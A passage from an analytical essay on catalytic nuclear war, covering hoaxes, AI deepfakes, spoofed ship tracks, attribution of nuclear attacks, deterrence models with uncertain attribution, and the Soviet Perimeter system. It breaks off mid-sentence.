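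According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008), Pakistan's information minister insisted that the call had come from "a verified official phone number" of the Indian ministry. Indian officials hinted that someone had manipulated the caller ID. A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported that investigators had identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant jailed in Pakistan for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said he had used a mobile phone the jail did not know about. He first rang Mukherjee's office and claimed to be the president of Pakistan. The Indian staff told him that the minister would be in touch and began to check. He then got through to Zardari and to Pakistan's army chief, but American security checks kept him from Rice. The investigators believed that the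 call from the Indian ministry's number was India's own check, which would explain why Pakistan had a genuine Indian number on record.

This account relies on unnamed investigators, and Pakistan's military spokesman said he could not believe that Sheikh had reached the army chief. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, also names Sheikh and wonders whether he acted partly out of boredom in prison.

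Rice's memoir suggests another source of the alarm. She recalls Mukherjee saying that Qureshi had misunderstood some stern words in a real telephone call, in which Mukherjee had told him that Pakistan was "leaving us no choice but to go to war". At the time, both ministers said that their conversation had contained no threats. If Rice remembered correctly, Pakistan's government had just received a harsh warning from the real minister, so the hoaxer only had to make an existing fear worse.

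One impostor apparently tried three governments that night. Routine checks by Indian and American staff stopped him, and he got through only to the third government, where aides had skipped such checks. The deception lasted about a day, long enough for armed aircraft to take off. It ended because the Americans could ask Mukherjee, the supposed caller, whether he had made the threat. A government with fifteen minutes to decide might not have reached him in time.

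### A fake report and ships that were not there

In December 2016, a false news story drew a nuclear warning from Pakistan. AWD News, an obscure website, attributed a supposed Israeli threat over Syria to Moshe Ya'alon as defence minister, a post he no longer held. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, missed the error and tweeted the warning in reply. NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences* reports that Israel denied the story, also on Twitter, and that Asif deleted his tweet.

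Reuters' *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world* (2018) traced AWD News, a site with about 12,000 visitors a month, to a network of more than 70 websites that promoted Iranian propaganda in 15 countries. The Express Tribune reported that an analyst at the security firm FireEye made the same connection. Reuters could not establish whether the Iranian government ran the network, and nothing suggests that its operators expected a nuclear threat in reply, let alone wanted a war. Asif learned of the Iranian link only when Reuters contacted him, after he had left office.

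Israel and Pakistan were not in a crisis with each other, and Israel could reply publicly because the threat was made on Twitter. NTI, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, worries more about a similar story appearing during a diplomatic crisis, when officials already expect threats.

Falsified ship positions come closer to forged evidence of an attack, because they appear to show armed forces on the move. Ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to avoid collisions, and public websites collect the signals. In February 2021 this data showed nine Swedish naval vessels apparently on manoeuvres, but the Swedish navy said the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, found a pattern that distinguished the false signals from real ones and searched for it worldwide. In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic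 Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, he reported that it appeared in track segments from August 2020 to July 2021 for nearly a hundred naval vessels, most of them American or European.

Bergman then compared the tracks of fifteen ships with satellite images from the same times. None of the images showed the ship at the position given by its suspect track. When the same ships were sending normal signals, the images showed them at the positions they reported. One set of false tracks put the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* and five other large warships about 20 miles off the Irish coast while news reports and photographs placed them in port. Other tracks, some confirmed as false and some only suspected, showed eleven warships from NATO countries and their allies entering Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea. Two Russian warships also seemed to enter the waters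 of Ukraine and Poland.

In the best-known case, the British destroyer *Defender* and a Dutch frigate appeared to sail from Odessa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol on 18 and 19 June 2021, while a live webcam showed both ships docked in Odessa. On 23 June the *Defender* did pass through waters that Russia claims off Crimea, and Russia said that it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. Britain denied this. Goward (2021) reported in *Who Moved the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship from Odessa* that, a week later, the American destroyer *Ross* appeared off Sevastopol while it was moored in Odessa.

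Bergman could not say who had made the tracks. *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that people usually associate this kind of falsification with Russian electronic warfare, and suggests the motive was either mischief or an attempt to build a case that the two ships were hostile. A Danish naval analyst interviewed in *HMS Defender* (Bateman, 2021) took the false voyage as a warning to the crews. On either reading, Russia would have been a party to the dispute, not an outsider trying to start someone else's war.

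The false tracks also could not have fooled everyone. Russian aircraft and coastguard vessels met the real *Defender* at sea, so their crews did not have to rely on a website to know where it was. A government without aircraft or radar in the area would find it harder to check a ship's position. The webcam in Odessa disproved one false voyage almost at once, but Bergman spent months confirming that the others were false. He points out that the *Defender* was broadcasting its true position when it passed Crimea. If it had not been, a false track could have shown it closer to the shore or manoeuvring aggressively, and a state that wanted an excuse to attack could have cited the data.

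### Fabricated video and nuclear rumours in 2025

When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, false material spread faster than either government could correct it. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes "unprecedented levels of mis- and disinformation" that still obscure what happened between 7 and 10 May. One video showed Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (2025) reported that the voice was AI-generated and the lips did not match the words, and a forensic specialist at Berkeley confirmed it. Several news outlets had already run the story by then and later deleted it, as Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video* documents.

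That video would make a poor trigger for nuclear war, because an admission of losses may encourage one side and anger the other but gives neither a reason to think missiles are on their way. Rumours about nuclear sites were more dangerous. Footage circulated that purported to show bombing in the Kirana Hills, where many people believe Pakistan has a nuclear facility. Republic World's *India Targeted Pakistani Air and Missile Bases Linked to Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure* summarises an assessment by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that India had struck Pakistani air and missile bases with some connection to the nuclear arsenal. A report of a strike on a nuclear site was therefore believable whether or not it was true, and a government that believed it might fear that its enemy was trying to disarm it.

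Pakistan also made a move involving its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons. BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* concludes that outsiders may never know whether the move was symbolic, strategic or a genuine alert.

Matt Korda, a researcher at SIPRI, told reporters that strikes on nuclear-related sites combined with "third-party disinformation" had "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis", according to ThePrint. In January 2026 the institute published a policy paper, SIPRI (2026), on how escalation can cross from one kind of warfare to another. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak N-clash* summarises SIPRI's warning that the fighting could "easily" have grown into a longer confrontation, with a nuclear clash possible. But SIPRI also found that neither country took the conflict to the level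 of a nuclear crisis. And the "third parties" who spread the fighter-jet video included Indian newspapers, which were not neutral outsiders trying to ruin both countries.

A month later, while Israel and Iran were fighting, a rumour appeared that fits the definition of catalytic war more closely. An AI-generated video showed the Iranian general Mohsen Rezaei claiming that Pakistan had promised to retaliate against Israel with nuclear weapons on Iran's behalf. Viewers noticed a watermark from Veo, Google's video generator, but the clip had already gone viral. According to a second rumour, Pakistan had warned Washington that it would launch nuclear strikes on Israel. Dawn's *Disinfo on nuclear backing for Iran swiftly dispelled* credits quick denials by Pakistan's leaders with limiting the damage. Those leaders included Khawaja Asif, who was defence minister again and had believed a fake story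 about Pakistan and Israel nine years earlier.

In The Media Line's *Pakistan Denies Rumors of Nuclear Strike Against Israel*, a Pakistani security official said that Indian social media users had spread the claims to drag Pakistan into a war. If true, the third party would be India, or at least some Indians. The accusation came from India's main rival a few weeks after the two countries had fought, and the official cited "clear evidence" without making it public.

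### Johnson's three scenarios

In these cases the deception cost little and led at most to a day's military alert. Johnson argued in 2021 that deception could have worse consequences, because three mutually reinforcing developments make nuclear crises harder to manage.

Three things could help make a false attack look real. The first is too much information. Modern command systems collect data from many more sources than staff can verify, and the US Navy has reported that it cannot keep up with the data from its existing systems. Johnson thinks overloaded people will rely on quick, intuitive judgement and, in a crisis, see what they already expect. The second is automation, which leaves less time to decide and encourages operators to trust the machine. The third is AI-generated disinformation. His article for the Modern War Institute cites research suggesting that people's existing beliefs,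 more than their gullibility, determine which fakes they accept. This would explain why a forgery can succeed even when it is easy to disprove.

He illustrates the argument with three fictional scenarios.

In the first, a non-state group carries out a cyber operation against two nuclear states and makes each attack look like the other's work. One of them, convinced that a larger attack is coming, strikes first, and the other sees this as unprovoked aggression. Johnson calls the method a "double-sided catalytic attack". Such an attack would be harder to clear up than the 2008 hoax. In that case, Mukherjee could tell Rice that he had made no threat, and India had no matching complaint. After a double-sided attack, each government has suffered real harm, and each hears a denial from the state it holds responsible. If the two governments were talking, though, they might find it odd that both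 had suffered the same kind of attack and both denied having started it.

In the second scenario, during a period of tension, a third party floods social media and public mapping platforms with false satellite images and location data that seem to show one state moving its mobile nuclear missile launchers. The rival state cannot tell whether the movement is real. Its military commanders press for action, and it launches what it believes to be a pre-emptive strike. Johnson allows that software might instead expose the forgery in time, or that the accused state might reassure its rival through private diplomatic contacts.

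In the third, a government hires hackers to make a fake video of a rival's senior commanders planning a surprise attack on another state. The hackers leak it into the AI-assisted systems that state uses to gather and analyse intelligence. The state attacks the rival, which escalates quickly because it fears losing its leaders.

Johnson's scenarios are least convincing at the moment of attack. Each moves from a false belief to a military strike in a sentence or two, a step nobody took in 2008 or 2025. In 2008, Pakistan's leaders believed for most of a day that India was about to attack them. They armed their aircraft and telephoned Washington, Beijing and the Gulf. A shorter deadline or a worse crisis could plausibly have changed their behaviour, but Johnson assumes that it would have.

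### Which deceptions would work on a machine

As Johnson describes them, all three of his scenarios depend on people. Leaders become convinced, commanders press for action, and somebody gives the order. Every real case above also depended on people. A phone call, a news story or a video would have no direct effect on an automated retaliation system whose trigger rule depends on explosions or missile tracks, because such a system has no input for them. If a rule of that kind had replaced Zardari and his aides, the call would have failed.

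False data in sensors or networks is the most difficult kind of forgery, but it would work best on an automated system. If a third party could produce the readings that a trigger rule requires, the system would act on them without anyone having to be convinced. Johnson's double-sided attack could work this way if it corrupted each side's warning data instead of alarming each side's leaders.

A hoax could also affect an automated system indirectly, by provoking a real military response that the system then detects. After the hoax call in 2008, Pakistan sent up fighters that Indian radar could have detected accurately. If India had had a system that raised its own readiness whenever Pakistan's forces raised theirs, the system would have reacted to accurate data, and checking the sensors for tampering would not have exposed the hoax.

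Machines that advise people fall somewhere in between. Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, imagines a "flash war" over Taiwan in which China and the United States each rely on an AI system that assesses threats and recommends responses. A collision at sea, followed by a wave of bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations, leads within an hour and a half to a recommendation for a limited nuclear strike. Political leaders authorise the exchange, but each side is relying on its machine's assessment of actions that the other side's machine prompted. Afterwards the designers cannot explain why the systems gave that advice. In a crisis like this, a forger could deceive the leaders indirectly, by feeding false evidence to the software that advises them.

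Johnson writes that nuclear states and experts broadly agree that AI should not make launch decisions, although he calls this consensus fragile. His third scenario could happen even if the consensus holds, because it requires only that a state let AI sort its intelligence, which is a much smaller step.

### How far the skill required has fallen

Convincing deceptions were possible before generative AI. The 2008 hoaxer used a telephone, and the 2016 story ran on a website. In 2014, Johnson recounts, people in a Louisiana parish received text messages about a toxic leak from a chemical explosion that had not happened, and false news pages and a video backed up the claim. With generative AI, one person can now fake a general's speech in a believable voice for very little money.

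Forged videos have reached large audiences despite obvious flaws. The false clip of Rezaei still carried the generator's watermark. EDMO's *The First AI War* collected fabrications from the Iran-Israel fighting, including videos of Pakistani missiles on their way to Iran in which the AI-generated trucks had no drivers. Iran's Press TV published a fake video of a missile hitting Tel Aviv, with a cartoonish explosion, and soon deleted it. But no government is known to have ordered an attack because of such a forgery, and intelligence services can check a video better than social media users can.

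Cheap forgery should also make people more sceptical, and some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose a leader in a crisis thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy is about to attack. Then a recording appears of enemy commanders discussing the attack. The leader should update in this way:

new odds = old odds × (chance of such a recording if an attack is coming ÷ chance of one if no attack is coming).

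The old odds are 1 to 9. In this example, a recording would surface before half of all real attacks. If forgery is difficult and such a recording appears in only one peaceful crisis in a hundred, the fraction is 50 and the leader's estimate rises from 10 to about 85 per cent. In Schelling's comparison, an estimate that high would make striking first look better if doing so halved the damage. The estimate rises only to about 12 per cent if forgery is easy and such recordings appear in 40 of every hundred peaceful crises, because the fraction is then 1.25.

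Easily made fakes are most dangerous to a leader who still treats video as hard to forge. Asif seems to have become more sceptical between 2016 and 2025. But a sceptical leader may also ignore a genuine recording, and can more easily dismiss an honest reassurance sent by video.

In 2022 Johnson expected AI to help attackers find software flaws unknown to the owners, and to make cyberattacks faster and harder to trace. By 2026 AI models were finding such flaws in ordinary software in large numbers. An attacker now needs less expertise to break into systems connected to the internet than when Johnson first wrote. States have also become more open about cyber operations. According to Asianet Newsable, SIPRI's 2026 yearbook singles out the overt use of cyber operations alongside conventional force in the India-Pakistan conflict as a troubling development.

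It is less clear that this helps anyone deceive a nuclear warning system. The usual view is that these systems have no ordinary connection to the internet and that much of their equipment is specialised or old, so an AI model that can search public software for flaws would have nothing to search. A third party that got in would still have to make satellites and radars show the same attack at the same time. It would also have little opportunity to practise, since a failed attempt might expose it.

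Johnson disputes the first part of this, writing of the "alleged" closed nature of these systems. He argues that even missile submarines, once thought hack-proof, exchange signals with the outside world and depend on outside suppliers and maintenance. He thinks connecting more modern equipment to nuclear command and control gives attackers more ways in. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) notes that the US Congress, in its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2022, required a "failsafe review" of safeguards against mistaken nuclear use, including use after a false warning of attack. AI also helps defenders. Johnson, who calls it a "double-edged sword", expects it to detect intrusions and find weaknesses before attackers do.

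Public evidence can't settle this argument. No publicly known incident shows an outsider feeding a false attack into a nuclear warning system, but a state that discovered one would have strong reasons to keep it secret. The evidence indicates that fooling people has become much easier and entering ordinary networks somewhat easier, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of the networks that a trigger rule would depend on. Isolation protects those networks only while they take data from a narrow set of sources. If a state adds commercial satellite images, ship tracks or AI summaries of public reports to its warning system, a third party could get a forged image into the system without breaking in.

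## Identifying the attacker and committing to retaliate under doubt

A government can dismiss a forged warning once it finds that no attack has happened. But if a real nuclear bomb has destroyed part of a city, or a missile is on its way, and nobody admits to sending it, the government has to work out who did. Missile tracking can give an answer within minutes, but laboratory analysis of bomb debris takes days to months, and intelligence and police work may take any length of time.

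### What a missile's track can show

In 2010 William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that a missile "comes with a return address", unlike most computer viruses. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), a paper on how to deter attackers who can hide, opens with his remark. Lynn was mostly right about missiles fired from land, because analysts can trace a missile's track back to its launch site. If the site is a known silo field, there is little doubt about whose missile it is.

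If a missile's track begins at sea, it shows only a patch of ocean, which is the difficulty Kahn raised about submarines. Even a track that begins on land doesn't show who gave the order or why. The National Academies recount that in March 2022 a malfunction during maintenance sent an Indian missile into Pakistan. Pakistan could tell where the missile had come from, but not whether India had meant to fire it. The missile carried no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate. The two countries are so close that early warning between them may not work well, which leaves less time to work out who ordered a launch and why.

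In Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* (2025), American satellites miss the launch of a single missile over the Pacific, so nobody knows who fired it, and it will reach Chicago in less than twenty minutes. Interceptors fail to stop it. A general urges the president to strike the likely enemies before they can take advantage, while a deputy national security adviser pleads for time and tries to get assurances from Moscow. The film ends before the president decides.

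Much of the public argument about the film concerned the interceptors. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency objected in an internal memo that its interceptors had hit their targets in tests for more than a decade, and outside critics answered that a real attack would be harder to stop than one missile without decoys. An objection more relevant to catalytic war is that the president could wait. One warhead cannot destroy the American submarines at sea, so he could retaliate just as heavily a week later, when he might know who attacked. In Schelling's terms, he would lose almost nothing by waiting unless a much larger attack was coming. The film's general fears such an attack because he sees other countries' forces going on alert, and a third party trying to start a war would want the president to hear such advice.

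### What bomb debris can show, and when

A bomb that arrives by truck or ship leaves no track, so investigators have to rely on intelligence, police work and nuclear forensics, which is the analysis of radioactive material to find out what it is, how it was made and where it came from. In 2008 a working group that included several former weapons scientists estimated how long the answers would take after a terrorist explosion. Its report, *Nuclear Forensics*, written for the American Physical Society and the AAAS (the American Association for the Advancement of Science), gives these approximate times.

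| Question | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Was it a nuclear explosion? | An hour or less |
| Was the fuel uranium or plutonium? | Hours to days |
| How old is the material, and how did someone produce it? | A week to months |
| What was the design of the device? | Weeks to months |

Within an hour, a government would know that a nuclear weapon had gone off but almost nothing about who owned it. Identifying the owner takes longer because people first have to collect debris from a radioactive site and get it safely to a laboratory. American soldiers and airmen practised this in Colorado in June 2026 during an annual FBI-led exercise, according to *Soldiers, airmen validate readiness during FBI-led nuclear forensics exercise*, published by DVIDS, the US military's news service. At the laboratory, scientists feed their first results into computer codes and analyse the material again, so they will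 have to revise some early findings.

A 2010 National Academies study expected "enormous" pressure to publish those early findings after an explosion on American soil. The American Physical Society and AAAS group recalled that after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, agencies that were supposed to know the facts made premature and mistaken announcements. After a bomb, a similar mistake could lead officials to name the wrong attacker.

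The work has become faster since 2008. According to the National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), the Air Force centre responsible for post-explosion analysis reviewed its tasks with its laboratories and found several that they could do at the same time. The public version of the study gives no new timings. But even at ten times the speed estimated in 2008, tracing the material would take most of a day at best, and a government that launches on warning leaves itself about fifteen minutes.

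Faster forensics might still not identify the attacker. It can trace the material to a reactor or an enrichment plant, and so to the state that produced it, but a thief may have taken the material without that state's knowledge. If a third party used stolen Russian plutonium, accurate laboratory work would lead investigators to Russia without any forged evidence. Laboratories also need samples or data from many countries to compare with the debris. If their records are incomplete, they may be able to rule out some sources without identifying the right one.

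Intelligence can fill part of this gap, sometimes quickly, because analysts may already have intercepted threats, noticed unusual movements or heard a government worrying about missing material. The National Academies committee wrote in 2021 that intelligence and law enforcement might matter as much as forensics, or more, in identifying who was responsible. It also warned that a wrong attribution could lead to "war against the wrong party". But the speed of intelligence depends on what someone happened to notice before the attack, so a government can't count on having an answer within fifteen minutes.

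American policy treats forensics mainly as a way to deter the culprit. The 2018 strategy against terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, quoted in The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*, says that deterring states from helping such terrorists requires the means to "quickly and accurately" attribute their support. Slow attribution can still deter a culprit who expects to be identified three months later, but it is much less useful to a falsely suspected state, which needs the answer before the victim retaliates. Governments also have an incentive to overstate their confidence in their forensics, so their public statements are weak evidence of how well it would work.

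Nuclear forensics lost priority in Washington in the years before the 2021 study. The first Trump administration shifted its attention from nuclear terrorism to competition with Russia and China, and a Pentagon agency stopped funding many research programmes at the national laboratories. The committee noted in passing that the two dangers overlap because states sometimes sponsor terrorists. They also overlap because a terrorist bomb of unknown origin could start a war with Russia or China.

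### Ayson's routes from a terrorist bomb to a great-power war

Robert Ayson worked out in 2010 how that might happen. In his main example, terrorists explode a nuclear device in the United States.

Several of Ayson's routes depend on a wrong or doubtful attribution. Investigators might trace the material to Russian stocks while Moscow denied losing any. Or the attack might come as such a surprise that American officials refused to believe a terrorist group had managed it alone and looked for a state behind it. They would quickly rule out Britain and France, and probably Israel and India, leaving a short list on which North Korea, Iran and Pakistan stood out. Ayson asked when they would also rule out Russia and China. If Washington had been trading threats with either, he thought, its leaders might assume the worst. The same could happen in reverse after an explosion in a Russian or Chinese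 city.

War could also start without a mistake about the culprit. The president would probably put American forces, including nuclear forces, on higher alert. Russia or China might take this as preparation for an attack on them and be tempted to strike first, though Ayson admitted that they would still expect a devastating reply. Or the United States might correctly identify the terrorists and attack them in a place that Russia or China considered too close to home. Ayson called one version, in which the terrorists' helpers were in Chechnya, far-fetched but perhaps not impossible.

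His conclusion, which Hayes quotes, is equally careful and goes no further than "just possible". Hayes adds that every nuclear-armed state would choose its moves partly by guessing how the others would interpret them, and that these states might disagree about one another's motives.

Ayson assigns no probabilities, and each of his routes to nuclear war depends on several governments making bad decisions in a row. The routes that begin with an alert are still worrying because a third party could succeed without deceiving anyone about who planted the bomb, so good forensics would not block them.

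### How existing suspicion helps the forger

Suspicion of Russia or China would matter so much in Ayson's story because people weigh new evidence together with what they already believe. The effect can be large, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a nuclear explosion has hit a country, and its leaders have narrowed the suspects to A, a rival nuclear power, and C, a third party that would try to frame A. The evidence points to A, which it would do with probability 0.9 if A had attacked and 0.6 if C had attacked and forged it. By Bayes' rule, the leaders should multiply their earlier odds that A was guilty by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5.

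In a crisis, they might have started with odds of 9 to 1 that any such attack came from A. The evidence raises these to 13.5 to 1, or a probability of about 93 per cent. If they had started with even odds, in a calmer time, the same evidence would raise them to only 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. Most leaders would probably hesitate to start a nuclear war at 60 per cent, but some would not hesitate at 93 per cent. Forgery therefore works best when the two powers already expect war.

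In the crisis, the forged evidence raises the leaders' belief that A is guilty only from 90 per cent to 93, because hostility between the two countries had already made them suspect A before C intervened. A would be in danger even if the forgery failed. The evidence would not point to A one time in ten if A were guilty, and four times in ten if C were. In that case, leaders in a crisis would still think A guilty with a probability of about 69 per cent.

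Waiting would help A far more. Suppose a laboratory reports three weeks later that the debris has features twenty times as likely if C attacked as if A did. The 93 per cent falls to 40, and the 60 per cent falls to 7. Leaders who retaliated on the first day would have acted on a belief they would have given up within the month. All these figures assume that C is on the list of suspects. If nobody has thought of C, the leaders will keep considering only what each piece of evidence shows about A.

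The United States made a mistake of this kind in 1998, although the attack was a computer intrusion and nobody was trying to frame Iraq. Baliga and colleagues recount that the Pentagon found intruders in its networks while it was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

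### A model of deterrence with uncertain attribution

The Bayesian example takes the initial suspicion as given. In practice, suspicion depends on how each possible attacker behaves, and their behaviour depends on whom they expect the victim to blame. Sandeep Baliga, whose earlier model concerned provocateurs, and two co-authors tried to solve for suspicion and behaviour together. They had cyberattacks in mind, but the structure of their model is general.

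One defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of whom has an opportunity to attack at any time. An attacker who takes the opportunity gains an amount *x* that only he knows, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him. The defender sees only a signal, not the attack. A "null" signal looks like business as usual, and the other signals point to particular attackers with varying reliability. The defender can therefore infer an attack that did not happen, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker.

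The defender loses *K* whenever someone attacks it. It gains *y* by retaliating against the guilty party, but gets *y* − 1, a loss, by hitting an innocent one. *K* is larger than *y*, so revenge never makes up for the attack. If *b* is the defender's belief that a given suspect is guilty, it retaliates when

*y* > 1 − *b*.

A defender with *y* = 0.1 therefore needs to be more than 90 per cent sure. In the invented example above, it would retaliate against A in the crisis but not in calmer times.

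An attacker compares his gain, *x*, with the extra risk of retaliation that attacking creates. Each signal adds to this risk the chance that it appears if he attacks, minus the chance that it appears if nobody does, with the result multiplied by the chance that the defender retaliates against him on seeing it. He attacks if *x* is greater than the sum of these amounts. If the defender would be just as likely to punish him when he had done nothing, the punishment gives him no reason not to attack.

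Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, meaning one outcome in which everyone is making the best choice given what the others do. In that equilibrium, if one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack more often too. The defender becomes readier to blame the more aggressive attacker for any attack it detects and less ready to blame anyone else, so the others have less to fear.

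The paper includes a version with false flags, in which one attacker can imitate the others. This attacker prefers to imitate a state that attacks often. It also prefers one whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a signal pointing to such a state is more convincing. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence chose this kind of cover when it used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea already had a reputation for hacking. For the same reasons, a catalyst would find it attractive to imitate a nuclear power with a record of threats and a recognisable arsenal.

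### When better evidence weakens deterrence

In the model, only some improvements in attribution always help the defender. Reducing false alarms helps because it makes every remaining signal more credible. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender can identify who carried them out. The defender would even be better off missing an attack than detecting it and being too unsure who did it to retaliate, though this hardly applies to nuclear explosions, which nobody would miss.

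Other improvements can backfire. Baliga and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, it fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. Signals that point to Saudi Arabia are always right, and signals that point to Israel are right about 76 per cent of the time, so Iran retaliates in response to either. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes half.

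Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. A Saudi-looking signal is now right only about 38 per cent of the time, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia no longer risks retaliation when its attacks look Saudi, so it begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence in the Israeli-looking signal to about 62 per cent, and Iran stops acting on that too. In the end both countries attack whenever they can and Iran never retaliates, although it detects more attacks than before.

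Being able to identify an attacker with certainty can also do harm. Suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, so that finding it proves North Korea was responsible. An attack from North Korean servers without the code now looks more like a false alarm, and the United States becomes less willing to respond to it. In the paper's example, North Korea goes from attacking at a quarter of its opportunities to attacking at a third.

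### What a defender gains by committing in advance

So far the defender has decided whether to retaliate after seeing the signal, when it is too late to deter the attack and its only concern is the risk of hitting the wrong party. It might do better by committing beforehand to retaliate more readily than it will want to at the time. Baliga and colleagues mention two ways to do this: military doctrine and pre-delegation, in which commanders are authorized in advance to retaliate. An automated retaliation system would bind the defender more strictly than either.

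"Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution" proves that when a defender commits in advance to the best retaliation strategy, every attacker attacks less often, or at least no more often, than it would without the commitment. The defender achieves this by retaliating more often after some signals. This seems to favour automation, but the best strategy does not always involve retaliating more often after every signal.

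In one example, there is a single attacker, and the defender receives a null, strong or ambiguous signal. The strong signal is three times as likely after an attack as without one, while the ambiguous signal is equally likely in both cases. If the defender waits for the signal before deciding whether to retaliate, it retaliates half the time after either the strong or the ambiguous signal, and the attacker strikes at every opportunity. If the defender commits in advance, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the ambiguous one. This deters the attacker whenever his gain from attacking is small, which is half the time.

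The ambiguous signal cancels out in the attacker's subtraction because he is as likely to set it off by staying peaceful as by attacking. Punishing him for it does not deter him and only adds to the number of innocent targets. Baliga and colleagues raise a similar objection to Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory. The location of a server is weak evidence of who attacked, so automatic punishment would deter more guilty states but also hit more innocent ones. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), a shorter piece for policymakers, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and "forbearance" when it isn't.

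### What this implies for a machine that retaliates

A machine that retaliates after ambiguous signals is therefore a bad commitment, even in a model that favours commitment, because its owner risks striking an innocent state and gains little or no deterrence. The model gives more support to a machine that responds only to strong signals, but three features of nuclear war weaken that case too.

Successful deterrence makes the remaining signals less trustworthy. In the example, the committed defender faces an attack in only a quarter of periods, down from half. Even strong signals are then right only half the time, yet the defender has bound itself to retaliate after three-quarters of them. A government might accept that error rate for retaliation in cyberspace, but could hardly accept it for a nuclear launch.

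The model also assumes that an innocent state hit by retaliation does not strike back, so a mistake does a fixed amount of harm. A nuclear power hit by mistake would probably strike back, and the mistake could then do far more harm than the original explosion. That would make *y* very small and the required confidence very high. In their conclusion, Baliga and colleagues imagine a state that blames the wrong attacker and so spreads the war to a third country. They add that doubt could also contain such a war, because a state that cannot tell who hit it may not retaliate at all.

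The feature that matters most for catalytic war is that nobody in the model wants someone else to be punished. Each attacker cares about his own gain and his own risk. A catalyst attacks precisely so that the defender will retaliate against A. The model needs only one more term to include him. Let *B* be what C gains if the defender strikes A. C then attacks if

*x* + *B* × (rise in A's risk of retaliation) > (rise in C's own risk of retaliation).

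An example with invented numbers shows how commitment changes this comparison. C has no other reason to attack, so *x* is 0, and *B* is 0.5. If C attacks, the evidence points to A six times in ten and to C twice in ten. The defender always retaliates when the evidence points to C, so attacking raises C's own risk by 0.2. If leaders act on evidence against A only one time in five, the left side is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06, and C does not attack. If a machine acts on that evidence every time, the left side is 0.3, so the commitment meant to deter A leads C to attack.

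So the owner of such a machine would have to judge a signal by how hard it is to imitate, as well as by how often it is accurate. In the ordinary version of the model, a signal that almost never appears by accident is a good basis for retaliation. But if C can produce that signal on purpose, C will choose it. The model's defender would know that C existed and could adjust by trusting the signal less. A machine with a fixed rule would keep responding to the signal in the same way until somebody changed the rule.

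The advice to be potent but patient is also hard to automate after a nuclear explosion of unknown origin. Gathering clear evidence of its origin takes weeks, and a state whose forces and commanders could survive that long would have little need for an automated retaliation system.

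## How a fixed trigger rule handles forged evidence

From the 1970s on, Soviet planners worried about how to retaliate if an American strike killed everyone with the authority to order it. The United States had the same problem, and its presidents gave some generals and admirals authority to launch under set conditions. Blair (2014) writes that Soviet leaders rejected such delegation because it conflicted with a political culture of central control. Instead, they dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter, the "Dead Hand", the best public example of a trigger rule for nuclear retaliation.

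### Perimeter's reported rule

Much of the public record comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who shared key details with the American analyst Bruce Blair, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system. Later accounts differ on some points but agree on the outline.

In peacetime, Russian forces physically cannot carry out a launch order. The leadership must first send a "preliminary command", according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. If the early-warning system raised an alarm and the General Staff's command centre accepted it as valid, the duty officer would set up a conference call, probably with the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the command from portable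 terminals known as nuclear suitcases. The command opens the communication channels but does not order a launch, so Podvig thinks the leaders might send it without overwhelming evidence.

The same command gives a reserve command post conditional authority to order a launch. Blair describes a similar step, in which the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message containing part of the unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow.

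Two more conditions then apply. Sensors must register nuclear explosions, and the reserve post must have lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post. According to Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a 2016 paper for RAND, the sensors measure light, radioactivity, shocks in the ground and air pressure. The whole rule fits on one line:

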